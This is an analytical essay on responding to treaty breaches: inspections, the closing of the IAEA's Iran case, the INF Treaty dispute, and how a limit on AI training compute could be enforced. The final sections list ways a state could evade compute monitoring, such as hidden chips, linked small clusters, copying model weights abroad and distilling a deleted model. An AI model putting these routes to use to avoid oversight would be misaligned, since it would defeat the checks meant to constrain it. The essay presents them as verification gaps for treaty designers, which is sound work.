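An innocent government can have good reasons to refuse an inspection. Military bases contain secrets that have nothing to do with the breach, and companies worry about their competitors. When Russian teams asked to visit two sites of the drug company Pfizer in 1994, Pfizer objected so strongly that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly did not think the visits threatened the company's commercial interests. But the industry's anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft agreement on verifying the biological weapons ban.

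Concern about secrets also makes a refusal harder to interpret. Suppose the other parties think it 50% likely that a government plans another breach, and that 80% of honest governments but only 10% of dishonest ones would agree to open inspections. By Bayes' rule, a refusal raises the probability to 82%, and an acceptance lowers it to 11%. If only 40% of honest governments would agree because they fear for their secrets, a refusal raises it only to 60%. Better protection for secrets therefore helps the inspectors as well as the inspected government, because honest governments then have fewer reasons to refuse.

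South Africa found a workable way to show inspectors its most sensitive papers without letting foreign weapons experts study its bomb designs. It let only the inspection team's leader and one colleague see them. The papers were in Afrikaans, so the leader chose a Norwegian who could read it. The two spent about four days in a vault comparing documents. Their notes went into a safe at the IAEA, and the inspectors later helped to burn the South African files so that nobody could use them to build another bomb. The files had to survive until the inspectors had finished with them, which is why Iraq's early destruction of its evidence did so much damage.

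A common compromise is managed access, which lets hosts cover equipment, restrict photographs or keep visitors out of certain rooms, as long as they find another way to answer the inspectors' question. A Liverpool factory that had packaged anthrax vaccine handled its Russian visitors comfortably with help from government advisers. But Kelly found that managed access failed in Russia because it requires a lot of cooperation, and hosts who abuse it create more suspicion than they remove. Baker is fairly optimistic that secrecy concerns can be overcome in general. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, and Baker thinks similar protections could make inspections of AI chips acceptable.

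Some governments demand the same access in return. Russia did, and Kelly thought this weakened the process by shifting attention from Soviet violations to unfounded claims about the West. He also conceded that the exchange of visits had kept the process going. A fair compromise is to allow some return visits, provided that inspections of the violator do not depend on them.

### When disclosure looks dangerous

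A government may also fear what others will do with a full confession. An enemy could use a list of weapons sites to choose targets, or might be tempted to attack if it learned that the weapons were gone. Saddam Hussein reportedly did not want Iran to know how weak Iraq had become. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels with NATO air support overthrew its leader. North Korean officials have often mentioned this since.

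A more common fear is that an admission will lead to further demands. Waldo Stumpf, who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, said his government had not disclosed its bombs earlier partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Iraq had a better reason to complain, because the Security Council had promised to lift the ban on its exports once it disarmed, but American officials made it clear that they wanted sanctions to stay while Saddam was in power. In the invented example, this is like cutting the reward for openness from 10 units to 3. An honest government would lose 4 units by letting inspectors go anywhere, so it would refuse as well, and the others would learn nothing from its refusal.

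To encourage full disclosure, the other parties can say in advance what the violator will get in return, and then keep their word. They can take the most sensitive information in confidence, as Kelly recommended, to keep it from the public and from countries that might want to copy the weapons. They can also let the violator remove its most dangerous items before it discloses everything else, if inspectors are there to watch.

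These fears do not excuse every refusal. Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons, so it did not need to worry that an honest account of the Soviet biological programme would lead to an invasion. It may have wanted to avoid embarrassment or protect its military secrets, but a confidential account and managed access could have addressed much of those concerns. Its refusal to open the military laboratories is therefore more suspicious than a similar refusal would be from a weak state with hostile neighbours.

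## Closing the case or ending the agreement

After inspectors have checked the remedy, the parties still have to decide what to do about the dispute, and sometimes they never do. The United States stopped mentioning the Krasnoyarsk radar in its public reports, and nobody has closed the case of the Soviet biological programme. A written decision is usually better, because without one later governments will argue about what their predecessors accepted.

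### Five possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Close the case fully | The remedy is complete, and little harm would follow even if the worst reading of intent were true | New evidence appears after the parties have given up their means of pursuing it |
| Close it with doubts on record | The remedy is good enough, and more questions would probably produce no more answers | The violator later treats the doubts as settled |
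| Keep it open under monitoring | Inspectors can still answer important questions | The violator stops cooperating because nothing it does ends the case |
| Suspend obligations | The breach continues, but the others want to leave a way back | The violator suspends its own obligations too |
| Withdraw | The agreement no longer protects the parties that obey it | The violator is free to do openly what it did in secret |

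The choice depends partly on how likely the worst reading of the breach is and how much harm would follow if it were true. Suppose the other parties to the invented treaty put the harm from a hidden weapons programme at 100 units if nobody is looking for it. Continued inspections would impose a burden of 2 units and cut the harm to 30, because the parties would probably find the programme in time to react. Leaving the treaty and rearming would cut the harm to 10, but the parties would lose benefits worth 20.

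If the chance of a hidden programme is 10%, the expected loss is 10 units for full closure, 5 for continued inspections and 21 for withdrawal. With these numbers, full closure is the best choice when the chance is below about 3%, and withdrawal is best only when it is above 90%. But if the inspections were poor and cut the harm only to 80 units, withdrawal would be best from about 26%. Parties that let their inspections lapse therefore have less reason to stay in the agreement when a dispute arises.

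A long lead time reduces the harm from misjudging a violator's motives. If the violator would need four years to rebuild its plant, the other parties would have time to respond. A party that leaves the agreement loses its remaining benefits, which may be worth much more to some parties than to others.

The precedent set by closing a case or keeping it open is harder to quantify. If the parties close a case while the violator is still withholding answers, other governments learn that stalling works. Keeping it open after the violator has cooperated fully teaches them that cooperation brings no benefit.

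### Iran's past weapons work

Iran admitted some of the activities that worried the IAEA but disputed their purpose. It has never admitted trying to build a nuclear weapon.

In November 2011 the IAEA set out evidence of Iranian work relevant to a nuclear weapon in 12 areas, from detonators to a missile warhead. On 14 July 2015 Iran and six major powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The same day, Iran and the IAEA signed a "road-map" for resolving questions about the past work. Iran had a month to explain itself in writing. The IAEA would then ask follow-up questions, hold meetings in Tehran and report by 15 December.

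Several of Iran's answers were poor, according to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). Iran said it had developed very fast detonators to prevent accidents with conventional explosives, and listed five such accidents, but they did not fit the dates of the detonator work. It said a foreign expert, who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme, had come to help make nanodiamonds. It refused to discuss some of its computer modelling of explosives because the work had conventional military uses.

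The worst dispute was over a building at the Parchin military complex. The IAEA had information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber there in 2000, suitable for testing the explosive parts of a bomb. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. From February 2012, when the IAEA first asked to visit, satellite images showed Iran replacing walls, demolishing nearby structures and scraping away soil. Inspectors entered the building in September 2015 and found neither the chamber nor the traces that long storage of such chemicals should have left.

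The IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003. Some work continued afterwards, but the IAEA found no credible signs of any after 2009. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. Iran denied that any coordinated programme had existed.

On 15 December 2015 the IAEA's Board of Governors closed the item by consensus. Its resolution, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), noted that Iran and the IAEA had carried out all the activities in the road-map on schedule, and "that this closes the Board's consideration of this item". In effect, the Board could close the item once the activities were complete, whether or not anyone was satisfied with the answers.

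### For and against closing it

The best argument for closure was that the nuclear deal depended on it. Iran had warned that it would not carry out key parts of the deal unless the Board ended the investigation, according to AFP's *UN watchdog decides to close Iran nuclear bomb probe* (2015). John Kerry, the American secretary of state, said the Board could now concentrate on verifying the deal (Kerry, *Adoption of the IAEA Board of Governors Resolution on Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2015). American officials estimated that the deal's limits on enrichment would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

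A confession would also have added little to what the major powers already believed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran’s Nuclear Past, Not its Future* pointed out that the findings largely matched the estimates of American and other intelligence agencies. The Board also kept some protection by declaring that monitoring under the deal would not change the IAEA's ordinary right to verify that Iran was meeting its obligations. It told the agency's director general to report at any time if there were "reasonable grounds to believe there is an issue of concern".

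Critics objected that the IAEA had left its investigation incomplete. Iran Watch's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* found that, for most of the 12 areas, the IAEA had merely repeated its evidence from 2011 because Iran had disclosed nothing meaningful. The Board also agreed to terminate its 12 earlier resolutions on Iran once Iran had taken certain steps under the deal. Those steps concerned Iran's current nuclear programme, so Iran did not have to say anything more about its past activities.

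### How the questions came back

In April 2018 Israel announced that it had taken a large archive of documents about the old programme from a warehouse in Tehran. The IAEA (2018) responded by restating its 2015 findings and noting that the Board had closed the issue. But the following year the agency asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material at four places. Inspectors visited three of them in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of processed uranium at each. They saw no point in taking samples at the fourth, Lavisan-Shian, because Iran had levelled it in 2003 and 2004.

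The director general's report of February 2025, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), gives the position on each:

| Place | What the IAEA believes happened | Status in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Workers drilled a disc of uranium metal and processed the flakes | "No longer outstanding" since January 2022 |
| Marivan | Explosive tests in preparation for the use of neutron detectors | "No longer outstanding" since 2023 |
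| Varamin | A pilot plant processed uranium ore from 1999 to 2003 | Outstanding |
| Turquzabad | Containers held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both | Outstanding |

The IAEA therefore closed two of these cases with doubts on record. It dropped the Marivan question after Iran gave a possible explanation for the uranium particles, but did not change its view of the tests. It dropped the Lavisan-Shian question because Iran was providing no information, the site was gone and many years had passed. This was practical, but it meant that destroying the evidence had helped Iran get the question closed.

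New evidence also undermined parts of the 2015 assessment. In 2015 the IAEA attributed a possible discrepancy of several kilograms of uranium at a Tehran laboratory to the limits of measurement, but in May 2024 it told Iran that measurement error could not explain the missing material. The IAEA had also seen no sign in 2015 of undeclared uranium processing beyond what Iran had belatedly declared, which is hard to reconcile with a pilot plant at Varamin.

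In May 2025 the IAEA went further, concluding that three of the places had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s (quoted in Reuters, *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) says the agency believed that four explosive tests at Marivan in 2003 had used full-scale implosion systems, which compress the core of a bomb. If so, calling the work feasibility studies understated it. Albright and his co-authors, longstanding critics of Iran's programme, thought even the new report was incomplete.

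Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA replied in its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) that the Board had settled these matters in 2015. It quoted the closing sentence of the resolution and complained that the IAEA had "reopened" Lavisan-Shian. It called the documents Israeli forgeries and attributed the particles at Varamin and Turquzabad to sabotage, for which it promised evidence later.

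The sabotage explanation is weak. The inspectors took the samples themselves, so the particle evidence does not depend on Israeli documents, and Iran had said in 2023 that it had exhausted its efforts to find the particles' origin. The complaint about reopening a closed file is stronger. The IAEA had told Iran that two of the questions were no longer outstanding, but then discussed all four places at length. The Board had also asked for an assessment of "past and present outstanding issues", almost the same words as in the title of the file it had closed (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)*, 2025).

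But Iran was wrong to treat the closure as a bar to new questions. The obligation to declare nuclear material does not end when the Board finishes discussing a report, and in 2015 the Board expressly preserved the IAEA's right to verify compliance.

### From the finding of 2025 to late 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. In its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board demanded explanations for two locations, not for the whole of the old weapons programme. It said the matter would end once Iran had provided the information and access and the IAEA had verified the answers. This was a much better test than the Board's 2015 one. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against the resolution and 11 countries abstained.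 Iran announced that it would open another enrichment plant.

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled the arrangement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution, according to the text of an IAEA report published by Tabnak. UN sanctions returned that autumn, although Iran, Russia and China dispute their validity. A second war began on 28 February 2026.

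In June 2026 the Board noted that Iran had done nothing for a year to remedy its non-compliance, and stressed that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement on its own (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The Arms Control Association thought the Council was unlikely to act, since Russia and China can veto any measure (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the damaged plants impossible.

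By late 2026 the old questions mattered less than the uranium and enrichment plants that inspectors could not check. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, and inspectors could check it. It is unclear how much survived, but the IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Inspectors have not seen any of the bombed plants since the first war. They have also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan and do not know its exact location (JNS, *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*).

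In November 2026 the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" towards inspections in Iran, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Earlier that month Iran had told the agency that inspections could not resume under American military threats. On 18 November the director general, Rafael Grossi, said the IAEA could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. In October he had said there was no sign of Iran trying to repair the damaged plants.

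### Was closing the case a mistake?

The closure in 2015 did not cause this outcome. Iran had begun storing the containers at Turquzabad in 2009, and inspectors had not found them while the investigation was open. The deal began to fail when the United States left it in 2018, after which Iran gradually abandoned the deal's limits.

Closure may even have helped the IAEA find the uranium. Under the deal, Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol from January 2016 until February 2021. The inspectors relied partly on it in 2019 and 2020, when they questioned Iran about the four places and visited three of them. There would probably have been no deal without the closure, and the inspectors might then not have got in.

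So the Board was probably right to close the file, but it did so badly. It merely "noted" a separate report containing the findings and doubts. In its resolution, it did not list the unanswered questions or say what kind of evidence about the past would reopen them. Iran might have refused a franker text, but a paragraph on these points could have prevented some of the later argument about whether the case was closed.

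In September 2026 Iran was still complaining that the IAEA changes its findings on issues it has technically resolved (Mehr News). A government that believes this, rightly or wrongly, has less reason to answer the agency's next questions.

### The 9M729: admitting a missile but not its range

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, having first raised the matter privately in 2013. For years Russian officials said they did not know which missile the Americans meant. In November 2017 an American official named it as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly as far as 500 kilometres.

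The American charge rested on two sets of tests. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either kind of test could look lawful by itself, because the treaty allowed the parties to test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. This inference depends on the missile being the same in both sets of tests, and the United States kept most of its evidence for that secret.

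On 4 December 2018, the United States, supported by its NATO allies, declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. American negotiators demanded that Russia verifiably destroy all its 9M729 missiles, their launchers and associated equipment.

On 23 January 2019, Russian officers instead showed journalists and foreign attachés a launcher and the missile's container at a military park outside Moscow. A general said the 9M729 was a modernised version of a permitted missile, the 9M728, and that a heavier warhead had reduced its maximum range from 490 kilometres to 480. The United States and its main European allies stayed away.

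The display did not show whether the missile was legal, because nobody can tell a missile's range from its container, and a government with an illegal missile could have held the same display at no risk. To learn anything useful, American engineers would have needed to measure the fuel tank and test the engine. They would also have needed to choose the missile themselves from a unit in the field, since Russia could have prepared one with a smaller tank. The Americans could still have attended and asked for this. By staying away, they made it easier for Moscow to say that Washington was not interested in a solution.

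The Krasnoyarsk dispute was different because the radar's location broke the rule, and that location was never in doubt. Russia admitted that the 9M729 missile existed, but not that it had the range that made it illegal. Treaty drafters can therefore make admissions more useful by basing rules on features that outsiders can see or measure.

### The end of the INF Treaty

On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it was suspending its obligations under the treaty and would leave it in six months. Russia suspended its own obligations the next day, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have forbidden.

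The reasons for patience with Iran were all weaker here. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the United States would have kept a legal claim by staying in, but no access to Russian missiles. Destroying the 9M729s would have restored only limited lead time, because Russia could lawfully build similar missiles for ships and aircraft. American officials also valued the rest of the treaty less than they once had, because it did not bind China, which had many missiles of this kind.

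Russia may not have wanted the treaty to survive either. Michael Krepon, by his own account speculating, wrote in Arms Control Wonk that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover weapons it thought Gorbachev should never have given up, and that Putin agreed. That motive would explain why Russian officials treated the dispute as "technical" but offered nothing that could have settled it. Podvig and Woolf, who write more cautiously of a "possible violation", note that worsening relations from 2013–2014 onward made technical solutions harder to find.

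Russia kept the missiles after the American withdrawal, and after August 2019 it was no longer breaking a rule by doing so. In October 2020 Putin offered mutual inspections of 9M729s in Kaliningrad and of American missile defence sites in Europe, which Moscow had long said could fire banned missiles. An offer of this kind in 2018 would have been worth testing. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired 9M729s at their country and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the general's figure of 480 kilometres for the missile's range was false.

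Leaving the treaty is easier to defend as a judgment that it no longer protected the United States than as a way to enforce it. European governments within range of the missiles had no vote on the decision, though they lost more from it than the United States did.

### A form of words for closing a case

The following draft would close the invented case of the reprocessing plant. In this example, the government has demolished the plant and surrendered 146 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors estimate that the plant produced 150 kilograms, give or take 7.5. Two of the other four governments still do not believe that the plant was built to save money.

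> 1. **Findings.** The responsible state built a reprocessing plant and ran it for eight months, in breach of the treaty. It acknowledges this. Inspectors have confirmed that the plant is gone. They have received 146 kilograms of plutonium, which is consistent with their estimate of what the plant produced.
>
> 2. **Remaining doubts.** The responsible state says it built the plant to save money. Two parties do not accept this explanation. The inspectors could not establish who approved the plant. By closing the case, the parties do not endorse any account of these matters.
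>
> 3. **Closure.** The parties will lift the sanctions listed in the annex within 30 days. They will take no further measures over the facts in paragraph 1 unless the case reopens.
>
> 4. **Continuing checks.** For ten years, inspectors may visit any site in the responsible state at 24 hours' notice. They will report to all the parties every year. The responsible state may not suspend these visits because of another dispute.
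>
> 5. **Reopening.** The case reopens if the inspectors report reasonable grounds to believe that plutonium from the plant remains undeclared, that another plant exists or existed, or that the responsible state gave them false information or destroyed evidence. It also reopens if that state refuses a visit for more than 30 days. The evidence may concern events before this decision. The parties will meet within 14 days of the report, and the responsible state may reply before they decide on any measures.
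>
> 6. **Other rights.** This decision does not limit the inspectors' ordinary powers and sets no precedent for other cases.

Paragraphs 4 and 6 draw on the Board's resolution on Iran, which also combined continued reporting with a statement that the deal set no precedent. The ten-year limit also has a parallel in that resolution, under which the Board was to stop considering the matter ten years after the deal's adoption, or sooner if the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. A fixed end date gives the responsible state a reason to keep cooperating, but the parties should base that date on how long a hidden programme might go undetected. The containers at Turquzabad, for example, went undiscovered for about nine years.

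A government will resist paragraph 2 most, since it wants closure to clear its name. The other parties can offer to print its explanation in full beside their doubts. They should not trade away the words about destroyed evidence in paragraph 5, because a state that can close a case by destroying evidence has a strong incentive to do so.

This wording would not have worked for the 9M729, because the two governments could not have agreed on paragraph 1. When a party admits only that an object exists, the other parties first need it to consent to a test of the disputed feature and to agree in advance which result would count as a breach.

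## When a state breaks a limit on AI computing power

No international limit on AI computing power is in force, so no government has yet broken one. Researchers have worked out how such a limit might operate and what the parties should do after a breach. Their designs borrow a good deal from arms control, but an AI model differs from a radar in that the violator can copy it in a few hours and, if it keeps its chips, rebuild it in days.

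Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Developers do this on thousands of specialised chips and measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The total is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Computing power is easier to limit than ideas or software because outsiders can find and count the hardware it depends on.

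### What governments have agreed so far

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). President Trump had said before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American proposal for incident alerts did not address export controls on chips. Neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it (VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*).

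In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said one likely trigger for using the channel was an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then a common threshold for telling each other about them. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

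The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But neither government has said how this would work or how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The leaders also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). On the same day, Trump said the United States opposed global AI rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

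An incident channel could still be useful if the two countries agree on a limit. It would give a government a quick, private way to admit a breach before anyone discovers it, when an admission is most convincing as evidence of good faith. IFP, an American think tank, recommends also using the talks to prepare verification methods.

That November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation that would let a government block risky training. Such a law could prevent some breaches, but it would bind companies and not other states. On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). They left enforcement and the role of governments open,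 according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), so the proposal does not settle what would follow a breach.

A breach would also be hard to establish under OpenAI's suggested measure, which combines perplexity (how well a model predicts text) with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code (InfoCom). A developer accused of passing the limit could dispute the measurement for years, much as Russia disputed the range of its 9M729 missile. A limit in FLOP is cruder, but inspectors can make their own estimate of the total from the number of chips, the hours they ran and the electricity they used.

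### The draft agreement and its deadlines

The most detailed plan for such a limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. The researchers propose a coalition led by the United States and China, but accept that the political will for it does not exist yet.

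The draft agreement forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. The upper limit is deliberately strict, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models that exceeded it. The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

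A party that discovers an over-limit run on its own territory must stop it and report it. If another party raises a concern first, Article XI gives the accused 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The chemical weapons treaty, on which the authors modelled this procedure, allows ten days. An unresolved complaint goes to an Executive Council, which can call for an inspection that the accused must admit within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it can:

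- require more monitoring, or restrict the state's AI activities
- require the state to give up AI chips
- call for sanctions
- recommend "protective actions".

The timetable of hours and days is meant to persuade the parties to wait for a ruling before they act alone, but Article XI sets no deadline for the ruling. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and an inspection needs their consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of 15 that decided by majority. The newer arrangement is probably easier for both countries to accept, but it leaves each relying mainly on its own intelligence services to detect a breach by the other.

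Article XII covers protective actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. Except in an emergency, a state should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any protective action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Security Council reviews the action, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

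Article XII applies to activities "aimed at" developing superintelligence, which seems to make intent important. Under the earlier version, unauthorised development over the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". That wording treats a laboratory that miscounted the same as one racing for superintelligence, and the text does not say how a state could rebut that assumption. Carlson's presumption about undeclared nuclear material was fairer, because it covered intentional failures and a state could rebut it. A compute agreement could likewise presume a bad purpose until the state has opened its records and inspectors have tested its explanation.

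Leaving the agreement would not help a violator much. It would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that period, and could still face protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues admit that enforcing this is difficult in practice, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

### A ladder of smaller steps

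*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes five steps for cases in which inspectors find suspicious but inconclusive evidence. These give states more options between asking a question and launching a strike. An admission settles whether a run exceeded the limit, but the same steps are useful for finding out why it did and whether other runs did too.

| Step | What it would mean after an admitted breach | Main cost |
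|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The state explains the run | Almost none |
| Focused investigation | Inspectors check more of the chips, records and staff at the site than usual | Time and disruption |
| More intrusive checks | Tests reveal more than a pass or fail, and inspectors may eventually read the code | Secrets |
| Precautionary pause | The state switches off some or all of its declared clusters | Lost computing time |
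| Partial penalty | The others impose part of the full penalty, or impose it with some probability | May be unfair to an innocent state |

The last step is meant to deter a state from adding up many small, ambiguous violations into a large one. For a serious violation that is beyond doubt, Baker and colleagues list stronger measures, including sanctions, export controls, an end to security guarantees, attacks, and breaking the limit in return. They would prefer these measures to deter violations without ever being used, since all of them harm both sides.

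They also suggest a way to tell whether a company broke the rule alone or with its government's support. A government should normally notice a huge training run on its territory before foreign inspectors do. If the agreement requires the government to report such runs and it reports the company, the company was probably acting alone. If the government doesn't report the run, it was probably involved.

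The test is sensible but easy to misread. A government that expects inspectors next week may report a company it had encouraged all along. A government may also stay silent because it supervises its companies badly, as South Korea's science ministry apparently did with its own laboratory. Silence is good evidence of complicity only if the government had the means to notice the breach. An agreement can require every government to install power meters and keep records of what large clusters do. Silence would then mean that officials had ignored the readings or that somebody had tampered with them.

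Under the draft agreement, the state is in breach whether or not its government was involved in the company's over-limit run, because each party promises not to permit such runs by anyone in its jurisdiction. But if the government was not involved, the other parties can more safely let it seal the company's chips itself.

### A run five times over the limit

Suppose a state admits that a laboratory trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the draft's limit, and blames an accounting error. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about this much computation to train gpt-oss-120B, which it released in 2025. The state's laboratory has 10,000 H100 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations per second.

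An honest engineer could make an error of this size. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text, two to make a prediction and four to learn from the result. An engineer who left out the four learning operations would record a third of the true figure. Chips also do a multiplication and an addition together in one step. By convention that step counts as two operations, and counting it as one would halve the figure. Both mistakes together would reduce a true count of 5 × 10^24 operations to about 8 × 10^23, just under the limit.

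Inspectors can test this story against the laboratory's schedule. The 10,000 chips together perform 10^19 operations per second, so a run at the limit takes 28 hours. The actual run took almost six days. If the engineers believed their figure, they should have expected to need the chips for about a day. If they booked six days in advance, somebody probably knew the figure was wrong, although a careless team might have copied the booking from an earlier project.

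Inspectors should therefore look at older runs too. If the laboratory used the same faulty formula for models that were far below the limit, the mistake is probably genuine. Inspectors can confirm the true total from power records and by repeating samples of the computation on chips that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe both methods. All of this evidence concerns whether the laboratory knew it was breaking the limit. To judge purpose, inspectors would have to look at what the laboratory trained the model to do, and to judge authority, at who approved the budget.

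Whatever the explanation, the other states will want the model deleted. But deleting the weights is a very weak remedy if the laboratory keeps its chips without monitoring, because it can train the model again. At 10^19 operations per second, the required 5 × 10^24 operations would take 500,000 seconds, or 5.8 days. That is hardly longer than the draft gives an accused state to answer the first complaint. The repeat would cost about $2.8 million at the rental price of $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates.

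The American negotiators' second test for the Krasnoyarsk radar, restoring the lead time, works better. For a training run, the lead time is:

**FLOP needed ÷ (unmonitored chips × FLOP per second per chip)**

| H100 chips left unmonitored | Time needed to repeat the run |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.8 days |
| 1,000 | 58 days |
| 160 | 362 days |
| 16 | 9.9 years |

To restore a lead time of about a year, the other parties can leave the state only about 160 unmonitored chips. The remaining 9,840 could keep doing permitted work, such as running existing models, while inspectors watch. Newer chips are faster, so a real agreement should limit total computing capacity, as the draft does by measuring every chip in H100 equivalents.

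These figures hold only if the monitoring works. If inspectors were already monitoring the 10,000 chips and missed the illegal run, those chips should count as unmonitored until somebody has found and fixed the fault. A government could also expel the inspectors and have a new model six days later. Moving the chips abroad or making the state give them up under Article XI would prevent that.

Confiscation is a heavy penalty, though. At the 2025 price, 9,840 H100s cost about $300 million, more than a hundred times the rental cost of the run. That looks out of proportion if the miscount was honest. Sealing the chips or putting inspectors in the building is a better first step because the other parties can reverse it.

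A violator might also have chips that it never declared. Twenty ordinary servers can hold 160 chips and are far easier to hide than a radar. The violator could also combine ten of the 16-chip clusters that the draft allows outside monitored facilities. The draft forbids owners to link these clusters and restricts research on training methods that would make scattered chips more useful.

### What deletion cannot reach

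The draft does not clearly require the state to delete the model. Article IV forbids *conducting* a run over the limit, and the open-ended list of measures in Article XI does not mention deletion. A state could argue that its breach ended when the run did. The draft could prevent this argument by also forbidding anyone to keep, use or share a model from an illegal run, just as a treaty can ban reprocessing plants themselves as well as their operation.

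Even a clear duty to delete would miss three things, the first of which is copies of the model. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $90 for a two-terabyte drive. Sending a copy to another country over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours.

The second is other models that learned from the deleted one. Developers often train a model on a stronger model's answers, which passes on some of the stronger model's ability. Suppose the laboratory saved answers totaling a billion fragments of text, which would take up only a few gigabytes. Training a model with 70 billion weights on them would take 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion operations, or about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. That is far below the draft's threshold for requiring approval, and 16 chips could do it in about seven hours. The second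 model would probably recover only part of the first one's ability, but the parties should still ask for the answers and a list of everything trained on them.

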